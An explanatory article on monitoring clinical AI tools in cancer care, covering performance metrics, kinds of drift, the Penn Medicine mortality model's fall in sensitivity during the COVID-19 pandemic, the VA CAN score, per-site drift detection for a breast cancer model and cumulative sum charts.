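# Monitoring clinical AI during cancer treatment: performance drift, missed adverse events and alerts to clinicians

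## How AI tools are used during cancer treatment and how they can fail after installation

Monitoring clinical AI means checking whether an installed AI tool still performs as well as it did when the hospital accepted it, and whether it gives clinicians useful messages. This is hard in cancer care because treatment runs for months, chemotherapy and radiation injure healthy tissue as well as tumours, and new drugs keep changing what a doctor can expect for a given patient. A tool that estimated risks accurately in its first year may estimate them badly in its fourth without any visible change on the screen.

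### Tools in use between diagnosis and the end of treatment

A risk score uses data already in a patient's electronic health record, such as age, diagnoses, blood results and recent admissions, to estimate the probability of an event within a fixed period. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022) describes a score from the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah that estimated each patient's chance of visiting an emergency department within 60 days. The team wanted to find people who might qualify for acute care at home. They counted a predicted risk of 20% or more as high, and 8% of patient encounters in past records reached that level.

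Much of what an oncologist needs to know is in free text, which older risk scores could not use. Large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, can summarise it. City of Hope, a cancer centre in Duarte, California, built one with Microsoft that scans years of treatment reports, notes and test results and writes a summary for the doctor before a visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *City of Hope uses Microsoft AI to generate patient histories*. In 2025 City of Hope announced that clinicians across its national network may use HopeLLM for such summaries. Clinical Leader (2026) reported that staff compare HopeLLM's output with human reviews.

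Language models are also used on phone lines. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported in December that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures workload and doesn't show whether any of the diverted callers needed a nurse sooner than they got one.

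In radiotherapy, staff build each patient's treatment plan from a planning CT scan over about two weeks, according to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*. The organs at risk, which are the healthy structures near the tumour, have to be outlined on up to a hundred slices of the scan. AI contouring software now draws these outlines, and the oncologist remains responsible for approving them. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, studied eight departments of England's National Health Service, six of which used products such as Limbus AI and Siemens's AI-Rad Companion. The first reviewer judged that 80% of 396 sets of AI contours needed minor edits or none and that 3.5% needed major ones. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* warns that failures are more likely where the anatomy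 is unusual or the image is poor.

Planning software, which goes further and proposes the beams and doses, is less common. In a 2025 survey of 80 radiation oncology staff, Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026, *ROECSG report*) found that 68 used AI, 60 of them for contouring and 16 for planning. The respondents volunteered, mostly through a mailing list and a professional meeting, so the overall rate of AI use is probably higher in the survey than in the field as a whole.

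### Alerts about patients and warnings about the tool

A patient alert notifies a clinician that a particular patient may be at risk. A model warning notifies the people responsible for an AI tool that the tool itself may have changed or failed. A hospital has to decide when to send each one, using different evidence for each decision.

A hospital could use the Utah score to send an alert whenever a patient's predicted risk reaches 20%. It cannot tell from one patient's outcome that the score has gone wrong, because four in five patients with a true risk of 20% will stay out of the emergency department, so it has to look at many patients together. If the alarm rate, the share of encounters that trigger an alert, rose from 8% to 14% within a month, the patients might have become sicker, or the laboratory might have changed how it reports a blood test. An alert would be appropriate only if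 the patients were sicker, and the clinician who receives it cannot tell which has happened.

A patient alert uses a threshold for predicted risk, while a warning about the model uses one or more thresholds for a monitoring statistic. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The group describes a lower warning threshold, which marks early concern, and a higher action threshold, at which someone must intervene. The statistic might be a loss of accuracy or the number of patients whose care would differ. According to the group, the threshold values depend on the clinical setting. A screening tool can tolerate more false positives, while a triage tool needs tight limits because a small rise in missed cases can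 hurt patients.

Contouring software sends no patient alerts, but it needs model warnings as much as a risk score does. Inverarity and colleagues found that only two of the eight English departments reported an audit after adopting AI. Such checks by the hospital are post-deployment monitoring, which is separate from the manufacturer's legal duty of post-market surveillance.

### Measuring performance

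Every patient with a risk score ends up in one of four groups. True positives (TP) got an alert and had the event; false positives (FP) got an alert and did not. False negatives (FN) had the event without an alert, and true negatives (TN) had neither. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true events that the tool flagged. One minus sensitivity is the false negative rate.
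- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the event whom the tool left alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that the predicted event followed.

This example assumes 1,000 patients, an event rate of 9%, and a tool with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The right-hand column uses half that event rate and the same sensitivity and specificity.

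| | Event rate 9% | Event rate 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 90 | 45 |
| True positives | 54 | 27 |
| False negatives | 36 | 18 |
| Patients without the event | 910 | 955 |
| False positives | 182 | 191 |
| True negatives | 728 | 764 |
| Alerts in total | 236 | 218 |
| Alarm rate | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 12.4% |

PPV falls by almost half although the tool separates patients exactly as well as before. With p for the event rate, the general formula is

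PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Clinicians receive almost as many alerts as before, 218 instead of 236, but each true alert now comes with about seven false ones instead of three or four. The same effect distorts many published results, because developers often test a tool on a sample with extra cases of the disease. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) caution in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from such samples may not hold in routine practice.

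Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not:

AUROC = P(score of a patient with the event > score of a patient without it), with ties counting half.

Pairing each of the 90 patients who had the event with each of the 910 who did not gives 81,900 pairs. An AUROC of 0.80 means that the patient with the event has the higher score in 65,520 of these pairs, compared with an expected 40,950 if scores were assigned at random.

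Ranking is not enough where a doctor acts on the number itself. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. In a perfectly calibrated model

P(event | predicted risk = r) = r for every r,

so that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the event. A cruder check divides the number of events the model predicts by the number that occur. If someone doubled every predicted risk below 50%, the order of those patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC among them, while every one of the probabilities would be wrong.

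### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a deployed model's inputs (X), or in how those inputs relate to the outcome (Y), that can alter the model's performance. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, classify drift by which probability changes.

When P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same, the patients or their measurements differ, but a given set of inputs still carries the same risk. Statisticians call this covariate drift. A cancer centre would cause it by opening a clinic for people over 80. The model may still rank patients correctly and even stay calibrated, but Rotalinti and colleagues point out that the share of patients above a treatment threshold can change substantially, which changes how many receive treatment.

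As an example of a changed measurement, Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast screening case in which an unchanged AI model recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment. They class this as covariate drift. Strictly defined, covariate drift is a change only in the distribution of inputs, but this update also changed what a given pixel value meant.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same inputs now go with a different risk. In oncology, new drug classes cause it. Checkpoint inhibitors, which free the immune system to attack tumours, have lengthened survival in many cancers, so a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate the risk of death for today's patients with the same age, stage and blood results. Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, note that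 the standard of care changes faster in oncology than in most fields. Changes in coding practice can have a similar effect even when the patients stay the same. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the definitions of some diagnoses changed, and a model built on the old codes could produce different results.

The event rate P(Y) can change too, which Guan and colleagues call label shift and the MHRA group calls target drift. In its pure form, only the proportion of patients who have the event changes; patients with the event look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then hold steady, but calibration fails (right-hand column of the table). For example, halving the event rate from 9% to 4.5% multiplies every patient's odds of the event by (0.045/0.955) / (0.09/0.91), or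 about 0.48, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% now has a true risk of 10.6%.

In practice, different kinds of change usually occur together. Hospitals suspended cancer screening early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and when it resumed, studies reported more cancers at an advanced stage. Many models use tumour stage as an input, and a more advanced stage also raises the risk of death, so the inputs and the event rate changed together. Rotalinti and colleagues consider measuring how much each cause contributes to a model's decline an unsolved problem.

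PREDICT Breast, an online calculator that doctors use when weighing chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery, is a well-measured case of slow drift. It is a conventional statistical model of survival rather than machine learning, but it can become less accurate over time in the same way. Its second version was built on data from women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) compared that version's predictions with English registry data for 2000 to 2017. It found that the model predicted between 17% and 58% more breast cancer deaths than occurred, depending on region, tumour type and length of follow-up. Among 27,674 women in the West Midlands with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, 1,509 died of breast cancer during up to ten years of follow-up. The second version predicted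 2,040 deaths and the updated one 1,600.

The AUROC for the same women was 0.793 with the old version and 0.804 with the new, so anyone who tracked AUROC alone would have seen almost no sign of the error. It still affected treatment decisions, because doctors compare the predicted risk with fixed cut-offs. Of 10,053 West Midlands women whom the old version placed at moderate or high risk, the new version moves 3,821 (38%) into the low-risk group, for whom the Cambridge Breast Unit would usually advise against chemotherapy.

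This was concept drift. Even after Grootes and colleagues adjusted for tumour features and treatment, the rate of death from breast cancer fell by 4% to 5% with each later year of diagnosis, and they could not say exactly why. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, a Swedish study of 3,015 patients aged 40 or under, found the same fault. The update roughly halved the average gap between predicted and observed ten-year breast cancer mortality, from 9.7 percentage points to 4.8.

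A tool can also change while the patients stay the same. Yost and colleagues point out that vendors update commercial language models without notice, and cite an earlier model whose accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% in four months. Two of the English radiotherapy departments changed contouring products during the study by Inverarity and colleagues, and several were replacing a product whose maker had left the market. A model warning has to catch these changes too, although they are not strictly drift because the software changed and not the data.

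### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

The direct way to find a failing model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but in cancer care this can take months, or a decade for a ten-year forecast such as PREDICT's. A hospital cannot tell that a prediction of death within 180 days was wrong until the 180 days are over, and by then the tool has made another half a year of predictions.

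Some outcomes are missing from a hospital's electronic record because patients receive care in several places and may die at home or in another hospital. Raclin, Narasimhan and colleagues at Stanford measured this problem in *Use of EMR data to validate performance of machine learning prognostic models* (2023). They trained a model to predict whether patients with metastatic cancer would survive for more than a year, then tested it on 1,184 patients whose outcomes they knew from a cancer registry. In the hospital's own record, 335 of these patients (28%) counted as lost to follow-up within a year.

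The AUROC was nearly the same with either source, 0.760 from the registry and 0.771 from the hospital record, but calibration differed. The model was well calibrated against the registry data, while the hospital record made it appear to consistently underestimate survival. This is probably because people whose deaths went unrecorded dropped out of the count, which left a group with better survival than the real one. A hospital that trusted its own record might have adjusted a sound model and made it too optimistic. Missing deaths therefore most easily distort calibration, the measure that best showed the ageing of PREDICT.

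Hospitals may also record side effects differently. Yost and colleagues observe that one hospital may count toxicity of any grade, another only severe toxicity and a third only toxicity that ends treatment, so the same patient can have different recorded outcomes. Blood test results can also be missing. In *From prediction to practice*, a study of chemotherapy patients at three UK hospitals, the researchers had to drop every record without complete blood results. This left 1,280 of 1,840 records from one hospital and only 144 of 530 from another, and more results were missing as treatment went on.

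While hospitals wait for outcomes, they can compare a model's recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier reference period and send a warning when the difference exceeds a set limit, as Guan and colleagues describe. One way to do this is with control charts, which plot a statistic over time against fixed limits. But if a new drug halves the risk of death for patients whose recorded data look the same as before, neither the inputs nor the predictions will change, and only the outcomes can reveal the error. The comparison can also trigger a warning when a change in the patients doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

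### How clinicians respond

An accurate tool can still fail because of how people use it. In alert fatigue, people pay less attention to alerts after receiving many that were wrong or unhelpful. In automation bias, people follow a tool's wrong advice, or miss what it failed to flag, because they rely on it.

Before a tool goes into use, a hospital can test it in silent deployment, which means running it on live patient data without showing its output to clinicians. Staff can check its accuracy, alarm rate and connection to the hospital's systems without affecting anyone's care. Alert fatigue and automation bias cannot appear during this period because clinicians do not see the output.

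## A mortality model at Penn Medicine that missed more patients during the pandemic

Conversation Connect is a machine learning model that Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has used since 2019 to find cancer patients who may be near the end of life. Before each oncology clinic visit, it estimates the probability that the patient will die within 180 days. If the estimate is 10% or more, the clinician may receive an alert suggesting an advance care planning conversation about the illness and the care the patient would want if it gets worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the model missed more of the patients who died, but its AUROC and calibration barely changed.

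### From health record to alert

Parikh, Manz and colleagues developed the model in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019), using the records of 26,525 patients who visited Penn's oncology clinics between February and July 2016, 4.0% of whom died within 180 days. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include age, sex, counts of diagnosis codes and blood test results from the previous 180 days. The 2019 version had 559 inputs, but Parikh, Zhang and colleagues give the number as 159 in the abstract and 559 in the methods of *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2022).

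Every Thursday the model scores the patients who have a visit in the following week. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes how each clinician then gets an email linking to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of the visit, a text message reminds the clinician to consider a conversation, unless the clinician has opted out for that patient or had a conversation with them in the past two months.

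The cap of six apparently kept many patients above the 10% threshold off the lists. While the alerts were running, a quarter of visits had a predicted risk of 12% or more, but only 14.4% of all visits counted as high-risk. At least two in five visits above the threshold therefore fell outside the high-risk group. A later report on the same trial describes lists of "6 or more" visits, but these figures fit a maximum of six better.

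### A trial of the alerts

Manz and colleagues tested the alerts in a stepped-wedge trial, in which clinics switch from usual care to the new method at randomly assigned times. Nine clinics, divided into eight groups, started with usual care in June 2019. Every four weeks, two more groups began to receive alerts, until all eight had them. During the control periods, the model ran without showing its predictions to clinicians. The alerts came with a weekly email that told clinicians how many conversations they had held and how they compared with their peers, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the feedback.

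*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 20,506 patients after 40 weeks. Clinicians recorded a conversation for 3.4% of high-risk visits in the control periods (59 of 1,754) and 13.5% with the alerts (510 of 3,765). The rate also rose among patients who were not high-risk, from 0.9% to 3.0%, perhaps because clinicians had become more used to thinking about prognosis.

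Among patients who died, the alert group was also less likely to receive chemotherapy or checkpoint inhibitors in the last 14 days of life (7.5%, compared with 10.4% in the control group). These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, but after adjustment for clinic and calendar period it was 0.25. A stepped-wedge trial needs this adjustment because the control periods come earlier. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on it, and only 24 control patients had received these drugs in their last 14 days. Deaths in hospital, intensive care admissions and hospice use did not differ between the groups.

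By the end of follow-up, 1,417 patients had died, including 622 (44%) who were not in the high-risk group. The tool was therefore missing many deaths before any drift. The trial ended on April 20, 2020, so nearly all the evidence that the alerts help comes from before the pandemic changed the model's performance.

### The fall in sensitivity in 2020

Parikh and colleagues studied the drift by comparing 237,336 visits at 18 clinics across three periods. They counted every visit with a predicted risk of 10% or more as high-risk, so the alarm rates in this table don't reflect the cap.

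| | January 2019 to February 2020 | March to May 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 141,969 | 27,582 | 67,785 |
| Alarm rate | 34.7% | – | 28.2% |
| Mean predicted risk | 13.2% | 12% | 11.0% |
| Telemedicine visits | 0.01% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no preceding blood test | 17.7% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Observed six-month mortality | 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity, first visit per patient | 58.8% | – | 42.3% |
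| Sensitivity, random visit per patient | 71.5% | – | 59.8% |

To separate the effect of the pandemic from any earlier trend, the researchers used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃tX

Here Y is the monthly alarm rate, t is the number of months since the start of the study, and X is 0 before the pandemic and 1 from June 2020. β₁ is the trend before the pandemic, β₂ is the sudden change in level, and β₃ is the change in trend. The researchers left out March to May 2020 to give the stay-at-home orders time to take effect.

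The alarm rate was falling by 0.26 percentage points a month before the pandemic, or about 3.5 points over 14 months. It then dropped by 6.7 points but rose by 0.83 points a month afterwards, so it had recovered much of the loss by December.

These figures come from the March 2022 preprint, whose abstract and main text differ slightly (the alarm rate before the pandemic is 34.7% in one and 35.0% in the other). The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), followed in November. It also found a "substantial and sustained" decline in the identification of high-risk patients, and added that calibration and overall discrimination (which AUROC measures) did not markedly decline.

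Among patients who died within 180 days of their first visit in each period, the model missed 41.0% before the pandemic and 57.5% (95% confidence interval 51.9% to 63.0%) in the second half of 2020. When the researchers picked a random visit for each patient instead of the first, this false negative rate rose from 29% to 40%.

In the trial, clinicians recorded conversations at 13.5% of high-risk visits and 3.0% of other visits once the alerts were on. If the same difference applied here, flagging the 17 additional missed patients would have led to about two more conversations at those visits.

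The true fall in sensitivity may be smaller than reported. Parikh and colleagues excluded patients seen in both periods from the calculation. There were at least 14,904 of them, which leaves at most 7,057 of the 21,961 patients seen from June 2020. Most of the remaining patients were probably new to the clinics and had short records, while the earlier group also included people whom Penn had treated for years. A short record tends to lower the predicted risk even without a pandemic.

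Some deaths in late 2020 may also be missing from the data. The researchers argue that a complete count would probably have lowered sensitivity further. That is true only if the model flagged a smaller share of the patients whose deaths are missing than of those whose deaths were counted.

### Why patients without blood tests appeared to be at low risk

Many patients lack a recent result for some blood tests. In the 2019 work, Parikh and colleagues replaced missing test values with the median across all patients and missing counts with zero. Because 96% of the patients survived for 180 days, the median is close to a typical survivor's result. The model's most important input was the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness. Albumin averaged 4.0 g/dL in survivors and 3.7 g/dL in patients who died. The substitution therefore gives an ordinary albumin value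 to a very ill patient who has had no recent blood test.

The results of the drift study fit this explanation. In the second half of 2020, the mean predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without preceding tests and 14.0% for visits with them. The middle half of the scores without tests lay between 1.2% and 1.4%, so the model gave most of these patients nearly the same score, and few can have reached 10%.

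The mean without tests was also 1.5% before the pandemic. A low score was probably reasonable for most of these patients then, since doctors order fewer tests for people who are well. In 2020, a missing test could also mean that a sick patient had stayed at home. This would be concept drift, in addition to the covariate drift from the growing share of visits without tests. The preprint does not report the death rate among untested patients, which would show how large the concept drift was.

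Parikh and colleagues checked whether patients had fewer tests than expected. They trained a regression model on pre-pandemic data to predict which visits would have preceding tests, based on patients' demographics and diagnoses. The model predicted that 81.2% of visits in the later period would have preceding tests, but 75.9% did, a shortfall of about 3,600 visits.

Telemedicine had a smaller direct association with predicted risk, which averaged 10.3% for telemedicine visits and 11.2% for in-person visits. Its main effect may have been indirect, through fewer laboratory tests, because patients seen from home were not already at the hospital to have them.

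Missing tests explain only part of the fall in scores. The mean predicted risk fell by 2.2 percentage points, but the rise in the share of visits without tests, from 17.7% to 24.1%, would have lowered it by only about 0.9 points on its own. The other 1.3 points came from patients who did have tests, whose mean predicted risk fell from about 16% to 14%. Some of these patients may have been healthier, since observed mortality also fell. Others may have visited less often and so had fewer tests or fewer recent diagnosis codes, which are also important inputs. But better health alone cannot easily explain the drift, because a lower death rate by itself would not change sensitivity.

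### Why AUROC and calibration barely changed

AUROC compares the scores of all patients who die with those of all who survive, so small shifts in scores across the 10% threshold hardly affect it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, which gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives. The predicted risk for 17 of the patients who die falls from 11% to 9%, and 50 survivors have scores between those values. Each of the 17 now ranks below 50 survivors they used to outrank, so the AUROC falls by 17 × 50 / 90,000, or about 0.009. It could go from 0.890 to 0.881 while sensitivity fell from 59% to 42%. If the survivors' scores fell in the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC.

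If the predicted risk for those 17 patients had instead dropped to 1.5%, each of them might have ranked below 500 survivors. The AUROC would then have fallen to about 0.80, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. This suggests that predicted risk for many of the newly missed patients at Penn fell only a little below 10%, although the AUROC in the journal version may cover a different set of visits from the sensitivity figures.

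Calibration is just as insensitive to such a change. In the example, the predicted number of deaths falls by only 17 × 0.02 = 0.34. If the mortality rates in the table refer to visits, as the other rows do, the mean predicted risk at Penn was 1.8 times the observed mortality before the pandemic and 1.7 times in the later period, a slight improvement in calibration on this crude measure. Physician's Weekly reported that an earlier validation had found that the model overestimated risk in patients it scored above 10%. Lower scores brought the average prediction closer to the observed mortality, but they also moved more dying patients below the threshold.

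*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predicted death in hospital after surgery, which happens in about 1% of cases. Here too, the AUROC of one type of model hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic, but its trade-off between PPV and sensitivity became much worse.

### What Penn could have tracked

Calculating the alarm rate requires no outcome data, so Penn could have checked it every week. With about 9,700 visits a month, chance alone would typically move a 34.7% alarm rate by about half a percentage point, or somewhat more because the same patients return. A drop of more than six points would have been noticeable even without a formal drift test.

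Staff would have to count all patients at or above the 10% threshold, including those the cap keeps off the lists. If one clinician's count falls from 20 to 12, the list still has six names.

A lower alarm rate may mean that patients are healthier or that the model is missing data it needs. To tell which, a hospital can track the share of visits without recent blood tests, and the mean predicted risk for visits with and without them. At Penn, the share of visits without recent tests rose by more than six percentage points, which pointed to a problem with the inputs.

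Sensitivity at the 10% threshold is the most direct measure of what went wrong, but it is imprecise and only available six months late. The confidence interval in the drift study implies about 300 deaths over the seven later months. A monthly estimate would be based on about a seventh of those deaths and have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in sensitivity. A hospital with similar numbers would need to pool several months of data to measure sensitivity, so it is better used to confirm a problem after the alarm rate and missing inputs have given an early warning.

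### The Veterans Health Administration's CAN score

Whether these checks work depends on how a hospital sets its threshold. The Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score gives more than five million veterans in primary care a percentile rank, based on their estimated probability of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Several VA programmes treat the top tenth as high-risk. Their alarm rate therefore stays at about 10% even if every predicted risk doubles or halves, so tracking it would not detect the change.

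Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared scores from December 2016 with scores from December 2020. PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which they calculated as 18,288 additional false positives. As at Penn, AUROC remained stable, but calibration got worse, mainly among patients with the highest predicted risks.

Most of the fall in PPV reflects a lower event rate. When the alarm rate is fixed,

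PPV = sensitivity × event rate / alarm rate.

Sensitivity was about 48% in both years, while the share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The formula gives a PPV of about 18% for the first year and 14% for the last. This also fits Kolla and colleagues' finding that the drift was no smaller when they refitted the model without the inputs that had shifted most, such as hospital stays, telehealth use and albumin.

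The five-year decline in PPV was uneven. PPV was stable for scores from 2016 to 2018, then fell from 18.4% for December 2018 scores to 15.7% for December 2019 scores and 14.3% a year later. Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic. But the 90-day outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only until March 2020, so the pandemic can probably explain only part of the 2018 to 2019 drop, which was the largest. Neither of their separate analyses, of 2016 to 2018 and of 2019 to 2020, covers that drop.

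The drift also affected how the VA judges its own care. One quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, while false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who had a visit. Parikh, who worked on both the Penn and the VA studies, told HMP Global Learning Network that palliative care can also help patients who are not close to death, but that the drift undermines the algorithm's purpose.

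Kolla and colleagues recommend choosing which metrics to monitor based on the tool's purpose. When a mortality model guides palliative care, they consider sensitivity critical because a missed patient may not get timely care. For a model that predicts only hospital admissions, they put more weight on PPV and the false positive rate because false alerts lead to unnecessary interventions.

### Retraining and later use at Penn

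Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent changes and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks but usually keeps patients in the same order, so it would rarely change who is in the top tenth of the CAN score. At Penn, where the threshold is a fixed risk of 10%, it could bring patients with scores of 8% or 9% back above the threshold. It would do little for patients without blood tests. Their scores are almost identical, so an adjustment large enough to flag one of them would flag nearly all.

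Parikh and colleagues advised health systems to consider retraining their models on pandemic data. But the scores had begun to return to normal by the end of 2020, so a model trained on data from the middle of that year could learn a pattern that no longer holds. The journal version calls for careful attention to retraining when a model's inputs come from the pandemic period.

Penn kept using the alerts, which had become usual care across its cancer centre, according to Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues (2021) in *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*. They planned a new trial that excluded clinicians who treated only leukaemia or bone marrow transplant patients, partly because the model performed less well for those patients.

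*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 4,450 patients who entered the trial between September 2021 and March 2022. The threshold was still 10%. With the usual text reminders alone, 112 of 1,004 patients (11.2%) had a recorded conversation within six months. The figure was 14.1% when clinicians also saw comparisons with their peers and patients received a short questionnaire beforehand.

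The trial's main text cites the model's pre-pandemic validation and doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether Penn had changed the model by then. The trial also can't show whether sensitivity had recovered, because it enrolled only patients the model had flagged.

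## Detecting drift statistically, before outcomes are known

Before outcomes are known, statistical tests can show whether a model's recent predictions or input data differ from those of a reference period by more than chance would explain. These tests can give an early warning, but a difference alone is not evidence that the model has become less accurate.

### One monitor per hospital for a breast cancer model

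*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a model that uses MRI scans to predict a pathological complete response, meaning that chemotherapy before surgery leaves no invasive cancer in the removed breast tissue. Nobody can check such a prediction until after the operation.

The researchers, some of whom work for the Spanish imaging company Quibim, took past scans from four sources and treated each source as a hospital. They used 235 predictions as a reference and played back about 300 others as if they came from new patients. One source supplied 171 of the reference predictions, while two others supplied only 11 and 14.

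Each site had its own software agent, which in this study is a small monitoring program and not a language model. The agent collects predictions until it has filled a window of fixed size, then compares them with the reference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of predictions at or below x. If 40% of the reference predictions and 65% of the new ones are at or below 0.3, then D is at least 0.25. The agent checks whether such a gap could be due to chance by repeatedly reshuffling the old and new predictions (1,000 times in this study) and counting how often a random split gives a gap at least as large. It reports drift if this happens in fewer than 5% of the reshuffles.

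The researchers compared four versions of this scheme with a single central monitor that pooled the predictions from all sites. In this table, sensitivity is the share of windows with drift that the monitor flagged, and PPV is the share of its warnings that were correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity). All figures are averages over many simulations.

| Monitor | Reference predictions | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | F1 |
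|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | All sites | 55.1% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 0.671 |
| One per site | All sites | 90.1% | 65.2% | 63.2% | 0.723 |
| One per site | Same site | 86.2% | 86.4% | 74.6% | 0.774 |
| One per site | Site's first live predictions | 65.7% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 0.685 |
| One per site | All sites, then blended with the site's own data | 81.8% | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0.743 |

The central monitor missed 45% of the windows with drift, partly because pooling dilutes a local change. If one site supplies a share w of all predictions and only that site changes, the gap in the pooled data is w times the gap at the site. The smallest site supplied about 6% of the test predictions, so even a complete change there could move the pooled curve by at most 0.06.

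Rafael-Palou and colleagues conclude that all four site-level schemes beat central monitoring, by 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points of F1. But F1 does not count drift-free windows in which the monitor correctly sent no warning, and in a working hospital these would be the great majority. With same-site references, each agent sent a false warning in 13.6% of drift-free windows, compared with 7.3% for the central monitor. If four agents made such errors independently, at least one would send a false warning in 44% of drift-free periods.

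Drift also took up between 20% and 50% of each simulated series, far more than it normally would in practice. If it affected only 2% of windows, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 11% for the same-site agents and 13% for the central monitor. The agents would still find more of the drift, but someone would have to investigate many more false warnings.

The choice of reference matters for a similar reason. One source supplied 73% of the pooled reference, so the other three sites could look different from it even if nothing at them ever changed. This probably explains why agents that used the pooled reference had the lowest specificity. A new customer of an AI company may have no reference data of its own, and for this situation the researchers designed the blended version:

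P_ref = λ × P_global + (1 − λ) × P_site

The weight λ starts at 1 and falls as the site's own predictions accumulate, and the agent updates the blend only while it detects no drift. This method came second in the comparison. It could miss a gradual change, because small monthly shifts that never trigger a warning would become part of the reference. The simulations did not test this because they contained only abrupt changes.

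Separate agents also help identify the cause of drift. Rafael-Palou and colleagues define the severity of drift as the share of agents that report it at the same time. A warning from only one of four hospitals suggests a local cause, such as a new scanner, while simultaneous warnings from all four suggest a change in the shared software.

The researchers simulated drift by inserting random numbers into the series of predictions, without altering any scans or checking whether the model's predictions had become less accurate. The windows were small, at 5% to 15% of a series, or roughly 7 to 21 predictions at the largest site. When an agent compares 7 new predictions with 11 old ones, D has to reach about 0.6 for the test to detect drift, so a hospital with few patients would notice only drastic changes. The study supports monitoring sites separately, but it gives little idea of how well the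 agents would detect a real decline.

### Cumulative sum charts

The agents in the breast cancer study judged each window separately. A small but lasting change can pass such a test every time, because no single window looks unusual enough. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page developed for industrial quality control in the 1950s, adds up small deviations instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − k)

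Here x_t is the latest measurement, such as a weekly count of errors, and the target is its normal average. The allowance k is the amount of excess over the target that does not count toward S each week. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later problem. The chart signals when S exceeds the limit h.

Suppose that staff audit 100 of a tool's outputs every week and normally disagree with 5. They want to know quickly if the number rises to 10. A common choice for k is half the change of interest, which gives 2.5. For h they might use four standard deviations of the weekly count. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.18, so h is 8.7. If every week then shows exactly 10 disagreements, each adds 10 − 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to the sum:

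| Week | Disagreements | S_t | Signal (S_t > 8.7)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | No |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | No |
| 4 | 10 | 10.0 | Yes |

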